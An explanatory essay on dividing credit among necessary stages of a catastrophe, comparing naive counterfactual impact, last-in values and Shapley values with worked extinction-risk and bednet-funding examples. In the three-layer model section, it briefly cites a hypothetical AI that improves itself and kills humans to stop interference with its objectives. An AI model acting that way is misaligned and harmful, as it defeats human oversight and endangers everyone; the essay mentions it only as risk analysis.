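# Counterfactual credit when every stage of a catastrophe is necessary

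## What does it mean for every stage of a catastrophe to be necessary?

Some catastrophes happen only if several separate things go wrong. To kill everyone, an engineered virus would have to get out into the world, spread despite attempts to contain it, and then reach people on submarines and in isolated settlements. If any one of these steps doesn't happen, humanity survives.

Having several places to stop the virus helps anyone trying to stop it, but makes it harder to work out what each piece of protective work is worth. The people who guard laboratories can say that without a release there is no pandemic, so preventing the release is worth as much as preventing the extinction. The people who build containment capacity and the people who stock refuges can make the same argument about their own work. Each group is right about its own step, even though there is only one extinction to avert.

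The same puzzle comes up wherever safety depends on layers. Defence in depth means stacking several protections so that one can fail without disaster. It began in military strategy and has since spread to many other fields, according to the EA Forum's *Defense in depth*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites Google DeepMind and OpenAI as AI developers that now appeal to it. Valuing a layer is harder than recommending one, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks of layered security for generative AI that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

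### The three-layer model

A simple model of extinction risk makes the puzzle precise. It comes from Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, who ask how a harmful process could get all the way from its origin to the death of the species. They find three layers of defence in its way:

- Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe strikes at all.
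- Response lowers the chance that a catastrophe, once it has struck, grows into a severe global one.
- Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, whether by killing everybody or by ruling out a long-term recovery.

To cause extinction, a risk has to get past all three. Its extinction probability over some period, say up to 2100, is therefore

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that it becomes a global catastrophe given that it has caused a catastrophe, and e is the probability that it causes extinction given that it has become a global catastrophe.

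A value of 0.05 for e means that a global catastrophe of this kind, if it occurs, has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The overall chance of extinction depends just as much on c and g.

The multiplication works because, in the model, every extinction is also a global catastrophe and every global catastrophe is also a catastrophe. A catastrophe strikes in a fraction c of possible futures, becomes global in a fraction g of those, and ends in extinction in a fraction e of the global cases, so extinction occurs in a fraction cge of all possible futures. The layers don't have to be independent, since a weakness shared by prevention and response is included in the model as a higher g.

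A *layer* is a defence against a *stage*, which is one of the events that must all occur for the catastrophe to happen. A *stage probability* is the probability that a stage occurs, given that all earlier stages have occurred. For example, response is a layer, and the stage it is meant to stop is the catastrophe's growth to global scale, which has stage probability g. An *intervention* is an action that lowers the probability of one stage. Real actions often don't fit this definition neatly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that the boundaries between their layers aren't crisp and that one activity may help at several, though they think most activities help mainly at one.

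The model covers very different risks. In the paper's asteroid example, the cause is outside human control, the damage is worldwide almost at once, and humanity starves because atmospheric dust stops crops from growing. In another example, an AI system improves itself unexpectedly fast and then deliberately kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives. Defences against these two risks would have little in common, but in both cases extinction requires all three stages.

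### Every stage is a but-for cause

The standard legal test for this kind of necessity is whether the outcome would have happened without the event. If it would not have, the event is a *but-for cause*. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a U.S. Supreme Court case about employment discrimination, Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion describes the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Gorsuch adds that events often have several but-for causes. A but-for cause therefore doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one. If a car crash happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn, each failure is a but-for cause of the crash.

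Suppose the extinction has happened, which means that all three stages occurred. Without the original disaster, there would have been nothing to grow. If the disaster had still struck but had not grown to global scale, it would have stayed regional and the species would have survived. If it had grown to global scale but the last stage had not occurred, humanity would have survived a global catastrophe. Removing any one stage would have prevented the extinction, so every stage is a but-for cause.

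That argument doesn't depend on probabilities. A stage that was nearly certain to follow from the one before is as much a but-for cause as a stage that took extraordinary bad luck. For example, once a large asteroid has caused a catastrophe, the catastrophe is very likely to be global, so g is close to 1, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about it. The growth to global scale is still strictly necessary for extinction, even though it's a bad place to spend money. The but-for test gives only a yes or no, and the answer is yes for every stage of a chain, so the test cannot rank the stages for a planner.

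Courts face the same situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the ordinary case of several causes as one in which the factors are "individually necessary and only jointly sufficient" for a harm. In Anglo-American law, each wrongdoer in such a case commonly bears full liability, even though the act was only one of the causes. The entry contrasts this with overdetermination, where each factor alone would have been enough. If two people light separate fires and either fire would have destroyed the house, neither fire passes the but-for test, because the house would have burned down without it. Courts hold both people liable anyway.

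If every stage of a catastrophe is necessary, blocking any one of them is enough to prevent it, so its prevention can be overdetermined. Suppose a laboratory's safeguards keep a virus from escaping, and the health authorities would have contained it if it had escaped. Humanity survives, but neither the safeguards nor the authorities were a but-for cause of its survival, because either would have been enough without the other. So even if a stage is necessary for a catastrophe, it doesn't follow that work to block that stage was necessary to prevent the catastrophe.

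A stage may be necessary for one route to catastrophe without being necessary for catastrophe in general. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, lay out a longer illustrative chain for AI. It runs from a hazardous process through real-world effects, large-scale spread and failed intervention to a civilization-scale catastrophe, and then through failed recovery to a permanent loss. They insist that each link in the chain needs its own argument. They also warn that blocking an essential step lowers the risk of that one pathway, and that nobody should draw conclusions about overall risk before checking for alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities. A risk may even enter their chain partway along, skipping the earlier stages.

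The three-layer model mostly avoids this worry because its stages are so broad. "A catastrophe strikes" covers every way for a catastrophe to strike, so extinction can't happen without it. But no actual project blocks a stage that broad. Better laboratory security, for example, closes off only one source of pandemics, so it lowers c but leaves it far from zero. Narrower stages are easier to block outright, but someone has to show that they are necessary.

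### A running example

Some invented numbers will make it possible to compare ways of valuing an intervention. Take a risk with stage probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05. The total risk is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%.

In 500 of a thousand imagined futures, a catastrophe strikes. It becomes global in 200 of those 500, and everyone dies in 10 of those 200. The other 990 futures avoid extinction without any new intervention, so the three interventions that follow improve on defences that already usually prevent extinction.

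Intervention A acts on the first stage, B on the second and C on the third.

| Intervention | Stage it acts on | Stage probability before | Stage probability after | Absolute cut | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A catastrophe strikes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 points | 20% |
| B | It becomes global | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10 points | 25% |
| C | It causes extinction | 0.05 | 0.025 | 2.5 points | 50% |

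The last two columns measure the same change in two ways. The *absolute cut* is the fall in a stage's probability in percentage points, and the *relative cut* is that fall as a fraction of the probability before the intervention. For example, A lowers the first stage's probability from 50% to 40%, which is an absolute cut of 10 points and a relative cut of 10/50, or 20%.

The two measures rank the three interventions differently. C makes the smallest absolute cut, a quarter the size of A's or B's, but by far the largest relative cut. A and B are equal in absolute cut but not in relative cut. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer relative cuts because the stage probabilities multiply.

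With all three interventions in place, the total risk is

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.025 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

Out of a thousand futures, a catastrophe now strikes in 400, becomes global in 120 and kills everyone in 3. Together the interventions have reduced the risk of extinction by 0.7 percentage points, preventing it in seven of the ten futures where it would have happened.

### Three rules and two questions

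How much of that 0.7 points belongs to A? In a simpler case, where each intervention would block its stage completely, any one of them alone would remove the full 1% risk. If three organisations each ran one and reported that figure, their reports would add up to 3 points of risk removed, from a risk that was only 1%. The partial cuts in the example also produce an excess, but a smaller one.

Three candidate rules assign a number to an intervention's effect. *Naive counterfactual impact* gives each intervention the whole difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it, with everyone else responding as they would in each case, and treats these differences as amounts that can be added together. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, gives each contributor its added value averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined. *Marginal risk reduction*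 is the fall in total catastrophe probability from one further intervention, given what is already in place.

All three rely on subtracting one state of the world from another, so they all need a *baseline*, the state against which to measure a contribution. For A, the baseline might be a world with no new interventions or one that already has B and C. Naive counterfactual impact and marginal risk reduction can even use the same subtraction. The first is naive because it then adds the separate contributions together.

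People also use these rules to answer two different questions. One is who deserves credit for a result. A foundation that wants to divide a prize among the teams behind A, B and C needs shares that add up to the prize. The other question is what to do next. A foundation with another million to spend needs to know how much the risk would fall if the money went to one project or another, and it doesn't need shares for that.

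The share of credit a project deserves can easily differ from the value of giving it more money. Suppose C consisted of stocking refuges, and the refuges are now full. The team behind C might deserve the largest share of the prize, while another million for refuges would achieve nothing. The legal test doesn't settle this, because courts ask about causes mostly to decide who must answer for a harm that has already happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a legal concept takes part of its meaning from its purpose. A number that is useful for assigning credit for past work may be a poor guide to spending, so anyone who quotes one should say which use it is meant for.

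Dung and Mai show how much independence can matter with an example of ten safety techniques, each with a 0.1 chance of failing. If the techniques fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they all fail in exactly the same circumstances, it is one in ten. The product formula can describe both situations, provided that each factor after the first is conditional on the earlier failures. In the second situation, the first factor is 0.1 and the other nine are 1.

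The running example also needs an assumption about the interventions, because real ones can interfere with each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who leave such interactions out of their model, mention that traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow down research on a treatment, so that a stronger response weakens resilience. For now, the example assumes that A, B and C each make the same cut to the probability of their own stage whether or not the others are in place, and that none of them changes the probabilities of the other two stages.

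## Why do individual counterfactual claims fail to add up?

Counterfactual impact compares two worlds. So does the but-for test, whose yes-or-no relation philosophers such as Andreas and Guenther (2022) call counterfactual dependence. People who evaluate charities and policies want an amount, so they subtract:

impact(i) = V(world with i) − V(world without i)

Here i is an actor or an action, and V measures whatever matters, such as lives saved or the probability that humanity survives. The "world without i" is the world that would have existed if i had not acted, including anything other people would have done differently.

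The formula calculates each contributor's impact without reference to anyone else's, so nothing in it makes the separate impacts add up to the total.

### Four necessary organisations

Suppose a research institute, a campaign group, a law firm and a funder together win a policy change that brings a benefit x. The change would have failed if any one of them had not acted, so each has a counterfactual impact of x, and the four impacts sum to 4x. But if none of them had acted, the world would have lost only x, so their impact as a group is x.

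Defenders of counterfactual impact respond to this apparent paradox by saying that all five figures are correct and that the mistake is to add up the four individual ones. To find the law firm's impact, an evaluator imagines a world without the law firm but with the funder. To find the funder's impact, the evaluator imagines the reverse. For the group's impact, the evaluator imagines a world in which nobody acts. The sum of the four individual figures corresponds to no possible world, because that world would have to both contain and lack the law firm.

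So the law firm can truthfully say that its work made a difference of x, but neither the firm nor anyone who reads all four annual reports can infer that the four organisations together made a difference of 4x.

### Letting others respond

Another mistake is to remove one actor and hold everyone else's behaviour fixed. Other people often act because of what the first actor did, or would have stepped in if the first actor had done nothing. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) calls the first effect *leverage*, a charity's influence on how others allocate their funds, and the second *funging*, spending that crowds out money someone else would otherwise have provided.

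Nuño Sempere gives bednet examples of both in *Shapley values*. In the leverage example, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) commits $1 million to bednets, and the Gates Foundation adds $400,000 in response. Without AMF, the Gates Foundation would have spent its $400,000 on something half as valuable. If an evaluator holds the Gates Foundation's behaviour fixed, AMF's impact is $1 million worth of nets. If the evaluator counts the Gates Foundation's response, the world with AMF has $1.4 million of value and the world without AMF has $200,000, so AMF's impact is $1.2 million.

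In the funging example, AMF again commits $1 million, but this time the British aid department, DFID, would have paid for $500,000 of nets if AMF had stayed out. Holding DFID's spending fixed now overstates AMF's impact. If DFID spends its freed money on something half as valuable as nets, AMF's true impact is $750,000, and if DFID has no other use for the money, it's $500,000.

| Case | AMF's impact | Other funder's impact | Sum of impacts | Total benefit |
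|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation adds $400,000 | $1.2m | $0.4m | $1.6m | $1.4m |
| DFID steps back and spends on something half as valuable | $0.75m | $0.25m | $1m | $1.25m |
| DFID steps back and has no other use for the money | $0.5m | $0 | $0.5m | $1m |

All the figures in the table account for how others respond, which avoids the mistake of holding behaviour fixed, but they still don't add up to the total benefit. The claims sum to more than the total in the first case, where AMF draws in another funder, and to less in the other two, where AMF replaces one.

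GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, uses an example about magic pills to show how much the treatment of other funders' responses can matter. A charity spends $5,000 on pills, which causes a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250. Counting both parties' costs in full gives $10 per life saved. Counting the government's costs at half, because its money would otherwise have done half as much good per dollar, gives $7.50. GiveWell now prefers to count only the charity's $5,000 and subtract the 250 lives lost elsewhere, which gives about $6.67. It thinks this best reflects the charity's counterfactual impact.

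In practice, these claims depend on guesses about what other funders would have done. In 2018 GiveWell put the chance that a marginal bednet distribution would go unfunded without AMF at about 40%, compared with about 70% for a seasonal malaria medicine programme funded by another charity, Malaria Consortium. It admitted that these estimates involved more guesswork than most of its analysis. GiveWell (2024) later defended using a single best guess, such as 20%, saying that it has to make grant decisions and relies partly on the bottom-line figure.

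The same adjustment applies to a catastrophe. In the running example, with B and C in place, the total risk is 0.375% without A and 0.3% with it, so A reduces the risk by 0.075 percentage points. Now suppose that, if A's team had done nothing, a government would have run a weaker version of the programme and lowered the first stage probability from 0.5 to 0.45. The risk without A would then have been 0.45 × 0.3 × 0.025, or 0.3375%, so A's impact is only 0.0375 points, half as much, even though A does the same work. The rest of this section again assumes that nobody responds in this way.

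### Causing a catastrophe and preventing one

Take a chain of n necessary stages, and suppose for now that an intervention either blocks its stage completely or fails. Let H be the harm if the catastrophe happens.

If all n stages occur, each is a but-for cause of the whole harm, H, so the claims sum to n × H. If a pandemic went through all three stages (release, spread and the failure of the refuges) and killed eight billion people, each stage would be responsible for all eight billion deaths. The claims would sum to 24 billion deaths, three times the actual number.

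If exactly one stage is blocked, that block prevented H and gets full credit, so the total is right. But if two or more stages are blocked, no single block was necessary, so each gets zero credit, even though together they prevented H.

| What happens in the chain | Each claim | Sum of claims | True group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All n stages occur | H caused | n × H caused | H caused |
| One stage is blocked | H prevented | H prevented | H prevented |
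| Two or more stages are blocked | 0 | 0 | H prevented |

So the laboratory team in the earlier virus example gets no credit if the health authorities would have contained an escape. The team did the same work either way, and may never find out whether the authorities would have succeeded.

The asymmetry arises because a catastrophe needs all of its stages, so blocking any one of them is enough to prevent it. Economists call contributions *complements* if each is worth more when the others are present, and *substitutes* if each is worth less. The stages of a catastrophe are complements and the blocks against it are substitutes. The four organisations that won the policy change were also complements, so their case is more like the stages of a catastrophe than the blocks against one.

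The same problem arises whether the outcome is good or bad. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time, and Sempere points out that each would have done so without the other. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero on a very large benefit. Sempere also describes a harm with the same structure, in which ten people independently replicate and release the language model GPT-2. The first release does all the damage, but each person's counterfactual damage is zero because the other nine would have released it anyway.

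Philosophers have long known about these cases, which David Lewis calls redundant causation in *Causation As Influence*. When two candidates have an equal claim to being a cause, he thinks it may be unclear whether to call each of them a cause or neither, but we can still say that the combination is a cause even if neither is. Newton and Leibniz's combined impact is then the whole of calculus, even though each man's individual impact is zero.

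Even when the claims add up, they may not describe the contributions well. In another of Sempere's examples, an organisation has one vacancy and seven qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. Whoever gets the job will produce 100 units of value. The organisation has an impact of 100 because it was necessary, while each applicant has an impact of zero because any of the others could have replaced them. These impacts sum to exactly 100, but the person who did the work is credited with none of it.

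### Partial protection

The interventions in the running example only lower the stage probabilities, so the relevant quantity is the risk each combination removes. The table shows every combination, with risks as percentages and reductions in percentage points.

| Interventions in place | Stage probabilities | Remaining risk | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 | 1.000% | 0 |
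| A | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05 | 0.800% | 0.200 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05 | 0.750% | 0.250 |
| C | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.025 | 0.500% | 0.500 |
| A and B | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.05 | 0.600% | 0.400 |
| A and C | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.025 | 0.400% | 0.600 |
| B and C | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.025 | 0.375% | 0.625 |
| A, B and C | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.025 | 0.300% | 0.700 |

An intervention's *first-in value* is the risk it removes when no other intervention is in place. For A, this is 0.20 points, as shown in the table. An intervention's *last-in value* is the risk it removes when all the others are in place. All three interventions remove 0.70 points, and B and C together remove 0.625, so A's last-in value is 0.075 points.

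| Intervention | First-in value | Last-in value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 0.95 | 0.475 |

Together the three interventions remove 0.70 points. The first-in values add up to 0.25 points more than this, and the last-in values add up to 0.225 points less. Both columns contain correct counterfactual comparisons and differ only in the baseline. A team is quoting a first-in value if it reports its impact as if nobody else were working on the problem, and a last-in value if it takes the others' work as given.

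The gap arises because each intervention removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. A cuts the first-stage probability by a fifth whether or not B and C are in place, so it always cuts the total risk by a fifth. When A comes first, the risk is 1%, and a fifth of that is 0.20 points. When A comes last, B and C have already brought the risk down to 0.375%, and a fifth of that is 0.075 points.

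Counting futures shows exactly what goes missing. Imagine 100,000 futures, of which 1,000 would end in extinction without any new intervention. If no intervention ever makes a stage happen, A would save 200 of these 1,000 by itself, B would save 250, and C would save 500. Some of these are the same futures. Multiplying the fractions gives the overlaps:

| Interventions that would each have been enough | Futures out of 1,000 |
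|---|---|
| A only | 75 |
| B only | 100 |
| C only | 300 |
| A and B, but not C | 25 |
| A and C, but not B | 75 |
| B and C, but not A | 100 |
| All three | 25 |
| None | 300 |

With all three interventions in place, 700 of the 1,000 futures avoid extinction. In 475 of these, exactly one intervention is enough to prevent extinction, so that intervention is a but-for cause of survival. In the other 225, at least two interventions are each enough on their own, so none of them is a but-for cause.

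The last-in values sum to 0.475 points because they count only the 475 futures that exactly one intervention would have saved. The first-in values count each future once for every intervention that would have saved it, so the 475 count once, the 200 with two sufficient interventions count twice, and the 25 with three count three times, for a total of 950. The partial case is therefore a mixture of the all-or-nothing cases. The last-in sum falls short because in some futures two interventions would each have worked and neither gets any credit.

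When at least two interventions like these have an effect, the last-in sum is always below the true total and the first-in sum is always above it. The gap between the sums depends on the size of the cuts. If each intervention blocked its stage completely, the first-in values would sum to 3 points, as in the simpler case earlier, and the last-in values to zero. If each made a relative cut of only 1%, the first-in values would sum to 0.03 points and the last-in values to about 0.0294, while the true total would be about 0.0297. Overlap between small projects therefore hardly matters, and their overlap with large existing protections matters more.

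### Overlapping malaria programmes

Malaria programmes overlap in the same way. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) describes a bednet campaign in Burkina Faso, where a malaria vaccine was also due to be introduced. Children eligible for the vaccine accounted for 60% of deaths under the age of five. GiveWell expected the vaccine to reach about 60% of those children and to reduce their mortality by 40%. The vaccine would therefore already be preventing about 14% of potential malaria deaths (60% × 60% × 40%) before the campaign began.

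If the nets prevent the same fraction of the deaths that would otherwise occur, with or without the vaccine, the vaccine lowers their value by about 14%. An estimate that ignored the vaccine would give the nets' first-in value, which is about 17% too high for a campaign that comes second. GiveWell now adjusts explicitly when it expects another programme to reduce the treatable burden by more than 10%.

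GiveWell also found a simpler kind of overlap, where the same protection comes from two sources. It had assumed that 5–10% of young children would have nets without its campaigns. After looking at survey data and talking to experts, it raised the figure to about 25–30%, which lowered the campaigns' estimated cost-effectiveness by 20–25%.

Besides leaving fewer deaths for each other to prevent, programmes can change each other's effects or costs. GiveWell found evidence that a newer type of bednet might increase malaria in areas that use certain kinds of indoor spraying. In Nigeria, delivering vitamin A alongside seasonal malaria medicine cut the cost of delivering each vitamin A supplement by about 23%. The running example excludes such interactions, so its gap comes entirely from substitution.

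### Is the failure to add up a defect?

Defenders of counterfactual impact say this isn't a flaw in the method, because "What would change if A stopped?" and "What would change if A, B and C all stopped?" are different questions. In the running example, the risk would rise by 0.075 points if A stopped and by 0.70 points if all three stopped. Adding up the effects of stopping A, B and C separately doesn't give the effect of stopping all three, and defenders say individual claims aren't meant to provide that figure.

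Some organisations accept this openly. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, considers a donor who would have given nothing if either GiveWell or Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge 10% of their income to charity, had not existed. The evaluation credits all of that donor's giving to Giving What We Can, and GiveWell could presumably do the same just as reasonably. Whitfield says the goal is "usefulness over 'correct' attribution", because, given that GiveWell exists, Giving What We Can's incentive to work with this donor should reflect the full amount given.

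But the same evaluation divides credit into shares elsewhere. It estimates that an average pledge produces about $15,000 in donations that would not otherwise have happened, and recommends assigning $10,000 of this to getting someone to pledge and $5,000 to supporting them afterwards. Without the split, it would count the same donations twice, once for recruitment and once for support. Whitfield calls this a thorny conceptual problem with perhaps no single correct answer, and describes the split as subjective.

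The defence is logically right, because the four organisations' figures of x are each correct, and so are the last-in values of A, B and C. But it only helps readers who don't add the figures together. A funder who reads three reports side by side will tend to add them, and for interventions on a single chain the total can be too high or too low, depending on a baseline that the reports may not mention.

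The figures do add up if the baseline moves after each step. If A is put in place first, it removes 0.20 points, B then removes another 0.20, and C another 0.30, for a total of 0.70. In the reverse order, C removes 0.50, B removes 0.125 and A removes 0.075, which also comes to 0.70. Every order gives the right total, but A's share is more than twice as large in the first order as in the second. Using the order in which the projects actually started would determine each project's share, but it would give more credit to projects that happened to start early.

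## How does the Shapley value divide credit among necessary stages?

If credit depends on who joins first, one remedy is to average each contributor's credit over every possible joining order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 for cooperative games, in which the amount produced depends on which players work together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

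The three interventions in the running example can join in six orders. In each order, an intervention gets credit for how much the risk falls when it joins, measured in percentage points.

| Order of joining | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| A, C, B | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| B, A, C | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| B, C, A | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.700 |
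| C, A, B | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| C, B, A | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| Average | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.396 | 0.700 |

The averages in the bottom row are the Shapley values. C gets about 57% of the credit, B 24% and A 19%. Each value lies between that intervention's last-in and first-in values, and the three add up to the total.

For the general formula, let v(S) be what a group S would produce by itself, with v equal to zero for the empty group. With n contributors, the Shapley value of contributor i is

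φ(i) = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, and s is the number of members in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since those members can arrange themselves in s! ways and everyone after i in (n − s − 1)! ways. For A, the formula gives

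0.20/3 + 0.15/6 + 0.10/6 + 0.075/3 = 0.133,

because A comes first in a third of the orders, after B alone in a sixth, after C alone in a sixth, and last in a third.

With two contributors, the Shapley value is the average of the first-in and last-in values. In the earlier bednet examples, Sempere's *Shapley values* gives AMF $1.1 million and the Gates Foundation $300,000 where one organization drew in the other. It gives AMF $875,000 and DFID $375,000 where DFID stepped back and spent its money on something half as valuable. Each pair adds up to the total benefit in its example, which the counterfactual impacts didn't.

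Ten contributors can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders, so a shortcut by the game theorist Guillermo Owen is useful for larger groups. *Computing System Signatures Through Reliability Functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) explains it as an integral. In this version, each contributor arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. When A arrives at time t, B and C have each already arrived with probability t, so on average A removes 0.2 × (1 − 0.25t) × (1 − 0.5t) percentage points. The average over all t is 0.2 × 2/3, or 0.133 again.

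### What the axioms say

Averaging over orders may look arbitrary, but only one rule has all four of the properties that Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group produces.
- Symmetry: two contributors who would add the same amount to every group containing neither of them get equal shares.
- Null player: a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
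- Additivity: if the same players take part in two games, each player's share of the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two games.

Shapley's own list had only three axioms, because his efficiency axiom also covered people who contribute nothing. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* applies the axiom to any group T such that nobody outside T ever changes what a group produces. The shares of T's members must add up to v(T), the amount T produces. If one person contributes nothing, the axiom applies both to the group of everyone else and to the group that includes that person. Both groups produce the same total, so that person's share must be zero.

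Popular accounts sometimes omit this detail. *Shapley values* uses the simpler version of efficiency and wrongly claims that the null-player property follows from the other three. Dividing the total equally among everyone, including bystanders, satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity. If a fourth team joined A, B and C and achieved nothing, equal division would still give each of the four teams 0.175 points.

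The same essay describes additivity as "order indifference", the idea that it doesn't matter who comes first, but these are different properties. The function v records what each group would produce and has no information about timing, so any rule calculated from v alone, including naive counterfactual impact, ignores who actually came first.

Additivity rules out some alternatives, such as splitting the total equally among everyone who contributes anything. That split satisfies the other three axioms, but it would give A, B and C 0.233 points each even though C adds more than A in all six orders. If additivity seems hard to justify, we can replace it with the axiom that a contributor's share should depend only on what that contributor adds to each group. Only the Shapley value satisfies this axiom together with efficiency and symmetry.

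Efficiency also rules out the Banzhaf value, which came out of work on voting power. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981) point out in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* that it has the same general form as the Shapley value, but with different weights. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every group that a contributor could join. In the running example, it produces 0.131, 0.169 and 0.394, which add up to 0.694 instead of 0.700. If three contributors are all needed, each gets a quarter of the credit and the remaining quarter is unassigned.

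The game theorist Hart describes another way to derive the Shapley value, which he and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 1989. Last-in values don't add up to the total the group produces, so Hart and Mas-Colell apply the same subtraction to a different quantity. They give every group a number, its potential, such that the members' last-in differences in potential add up to what the group produces. Only one potential function has this property, and its differences are the Shapley values. The potential of A, B and C together is 0.821 and that of B and C is 0.6875, so A's Shapley value is 0.133.

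### When everyone is needed

*The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, motivates Shapley's axioms with a case in which n contributors produce a benefit of 1 together and nothing if anyone is missing.

In any order, the benefit appears only when the last contributor joins. Each of the n contributors comes last in the same number of orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/n of the benefit. The four organisations that won the policy change therefore get x/4 each, for a total of x. When all three stages of an extinction occur, each stage gets a third of the responsibility. This holds even if one stage was nearly certain to follow from another, because v reflects only the fact that all three were needed.

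Preventing a catastrophe takes only one successful block. If n blocks would each work, the first one added provides the whole benefit. Each block comes first in the same number of orders, so each again gets 1/n of the credit.

The two answers match because the games are *duals*. The dual of a game values a group by how much would be lost if that group left:

v*(S) = v(everyone) − v(everyone except S)

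When every contributor is needed, the whole benefit is lost if any one contributor leaves. Any one contributor is therefore worth the whole benefit in the dual game, which is the case where one block is enough.

A game and its dual always have the same Shapley values. What i adds to the earlier contributors in the dual equals what i adds to the later contributors in the original game. The Shapley value averages over every order, and reversing an order swaps the earlier and later contributors, so the two averages are equal. Arriaza, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components*, note the same property for a measure that reliability engineers use, which equals the Shapley value when the components are identical.

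This removes the asymmetry between causing a catastrophe and preventing one:

| What happens in the chain | Each naive claim | Each Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| All n stages occur | H caused | H/n caused |
| One stage is blocked | H prevented | H prevented |
| k stages are blocked (k of 2 or more) | 0 | H/k prevented |

Under the Shapley value, the laboratory and the health authorities, either of which would have stopped the virus, each get half the credit. *Shapley values* likewise gives Newton and Leibniz each half the credit for calculus, and divides 10 million units of damage equally among the ten people who release GPT-2.

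The example of the organisation with one vacancy and seven applicants mixes the two cases, because producing the 100 units requires the organisation and any one applicant. The organisation adds all 100 units unless it comes before all seven applicants, which happens in one-eighth of the possible orders. Its Shapley value is therefore 87.5, and each applicant's is about 1.8. Sempere's essay gives 85.71 and 2.38, which are the values for six applicants.

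Partial interventions work in the same way. In the earlier count of 1,000 doomed futures, let the interventions that would each have been enough split every saved future equally. A then gets all of the 75 that only A would have saved, half of the 25 it shares with B and of the 75 it shares with C, and a third of the 25 it shares with both:

75 + 25/2 + 75/2 + 25/3 = 133.3 futures.

A's Shapley value is 0.133 percentage points. Additivity allows this calculation because it makes the credit for reducing a risk equal to the average of the credit due in each possible future. The Shapley value counts each shared future once and divides the credit for it.

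### The answer still depends on the baseline

Because of the duality, an evaluator gets the same Shapley values whether they start with no interventions and add them or start with all three and remove them. But someone still has to decide which contributions to count and which to treat as background.

The calculations so far have taken the existing defences as given. To credit them as well, an evaluator would start from a world without any defences, where every stage is certain and the probability of extinction is 1. The existing defences lower the stage probabilities to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, which reduces the risk to 0.01 and averts 0.99. Averaging over the six orders in which the defences could be added splits the 0.99 into 0.2075 for prevention, 0.26 for response and 0.5225 for resilience.

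These shares are far from equal, even though every stage is necessary. Each defence would get a third of the credit if all three could completely block their stages. Here prevention alone would halve the risk, while resilience alone would remove 95% of it. The necessity of the stages determines how to divide responsibility when all of them occur, but credit for the defences also depends on how well each one works.

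The choice matters even more if old and new defences count together. Suppose that A would cut the first-stage probability by a fifth even without the existing prevention, and that the effects of B and C likewise don't depend on the older defences at their stages. The six contributors can now be added in 720 orders, and the total reduction is 99.7 percentage points. A's Shapley value is about 5.7 points, 43 times its earlier value of 0.133.

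A removes a fifth of the remaining risk in both calculations, but in many of the 720 orders it joins before the strong old defences, when a fifth is a large amount. Together A, B and C get about 28.5 points of credit for interventions that lowered the risk by 0.7 points. That figure might suit a history of everything humanity has done to avoid extinction. For a prize that rewards the three new teams, it makes more sense to start with the old defences already in place.

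### The answer depends on who counts as one contributor

The equal split depends on how finely someone describes the chain, even when the catastrophe is the same. Suppose an analyst divides one of three stages, "a catastrophe strikes", into "a virus escapes from a laboratory" and "nobody catches the escape in time". If both are necessary, the chain now has four stages, each with a quarter of the responsibility. The two new stages together have half the responsibility, up from a third for the stage they replaced, and the other two stages fall from a third each to a quarter each.

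*Shapley values* gives a vaccination example in which the effect is larger. An Indian state with 10 million inhabitants spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of them. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, which raises the vaccination rate to 35%. The reminders would achieve nothing without the government's programme, so the Shapley value credits each with half of the extra 500,000 vaccinations.

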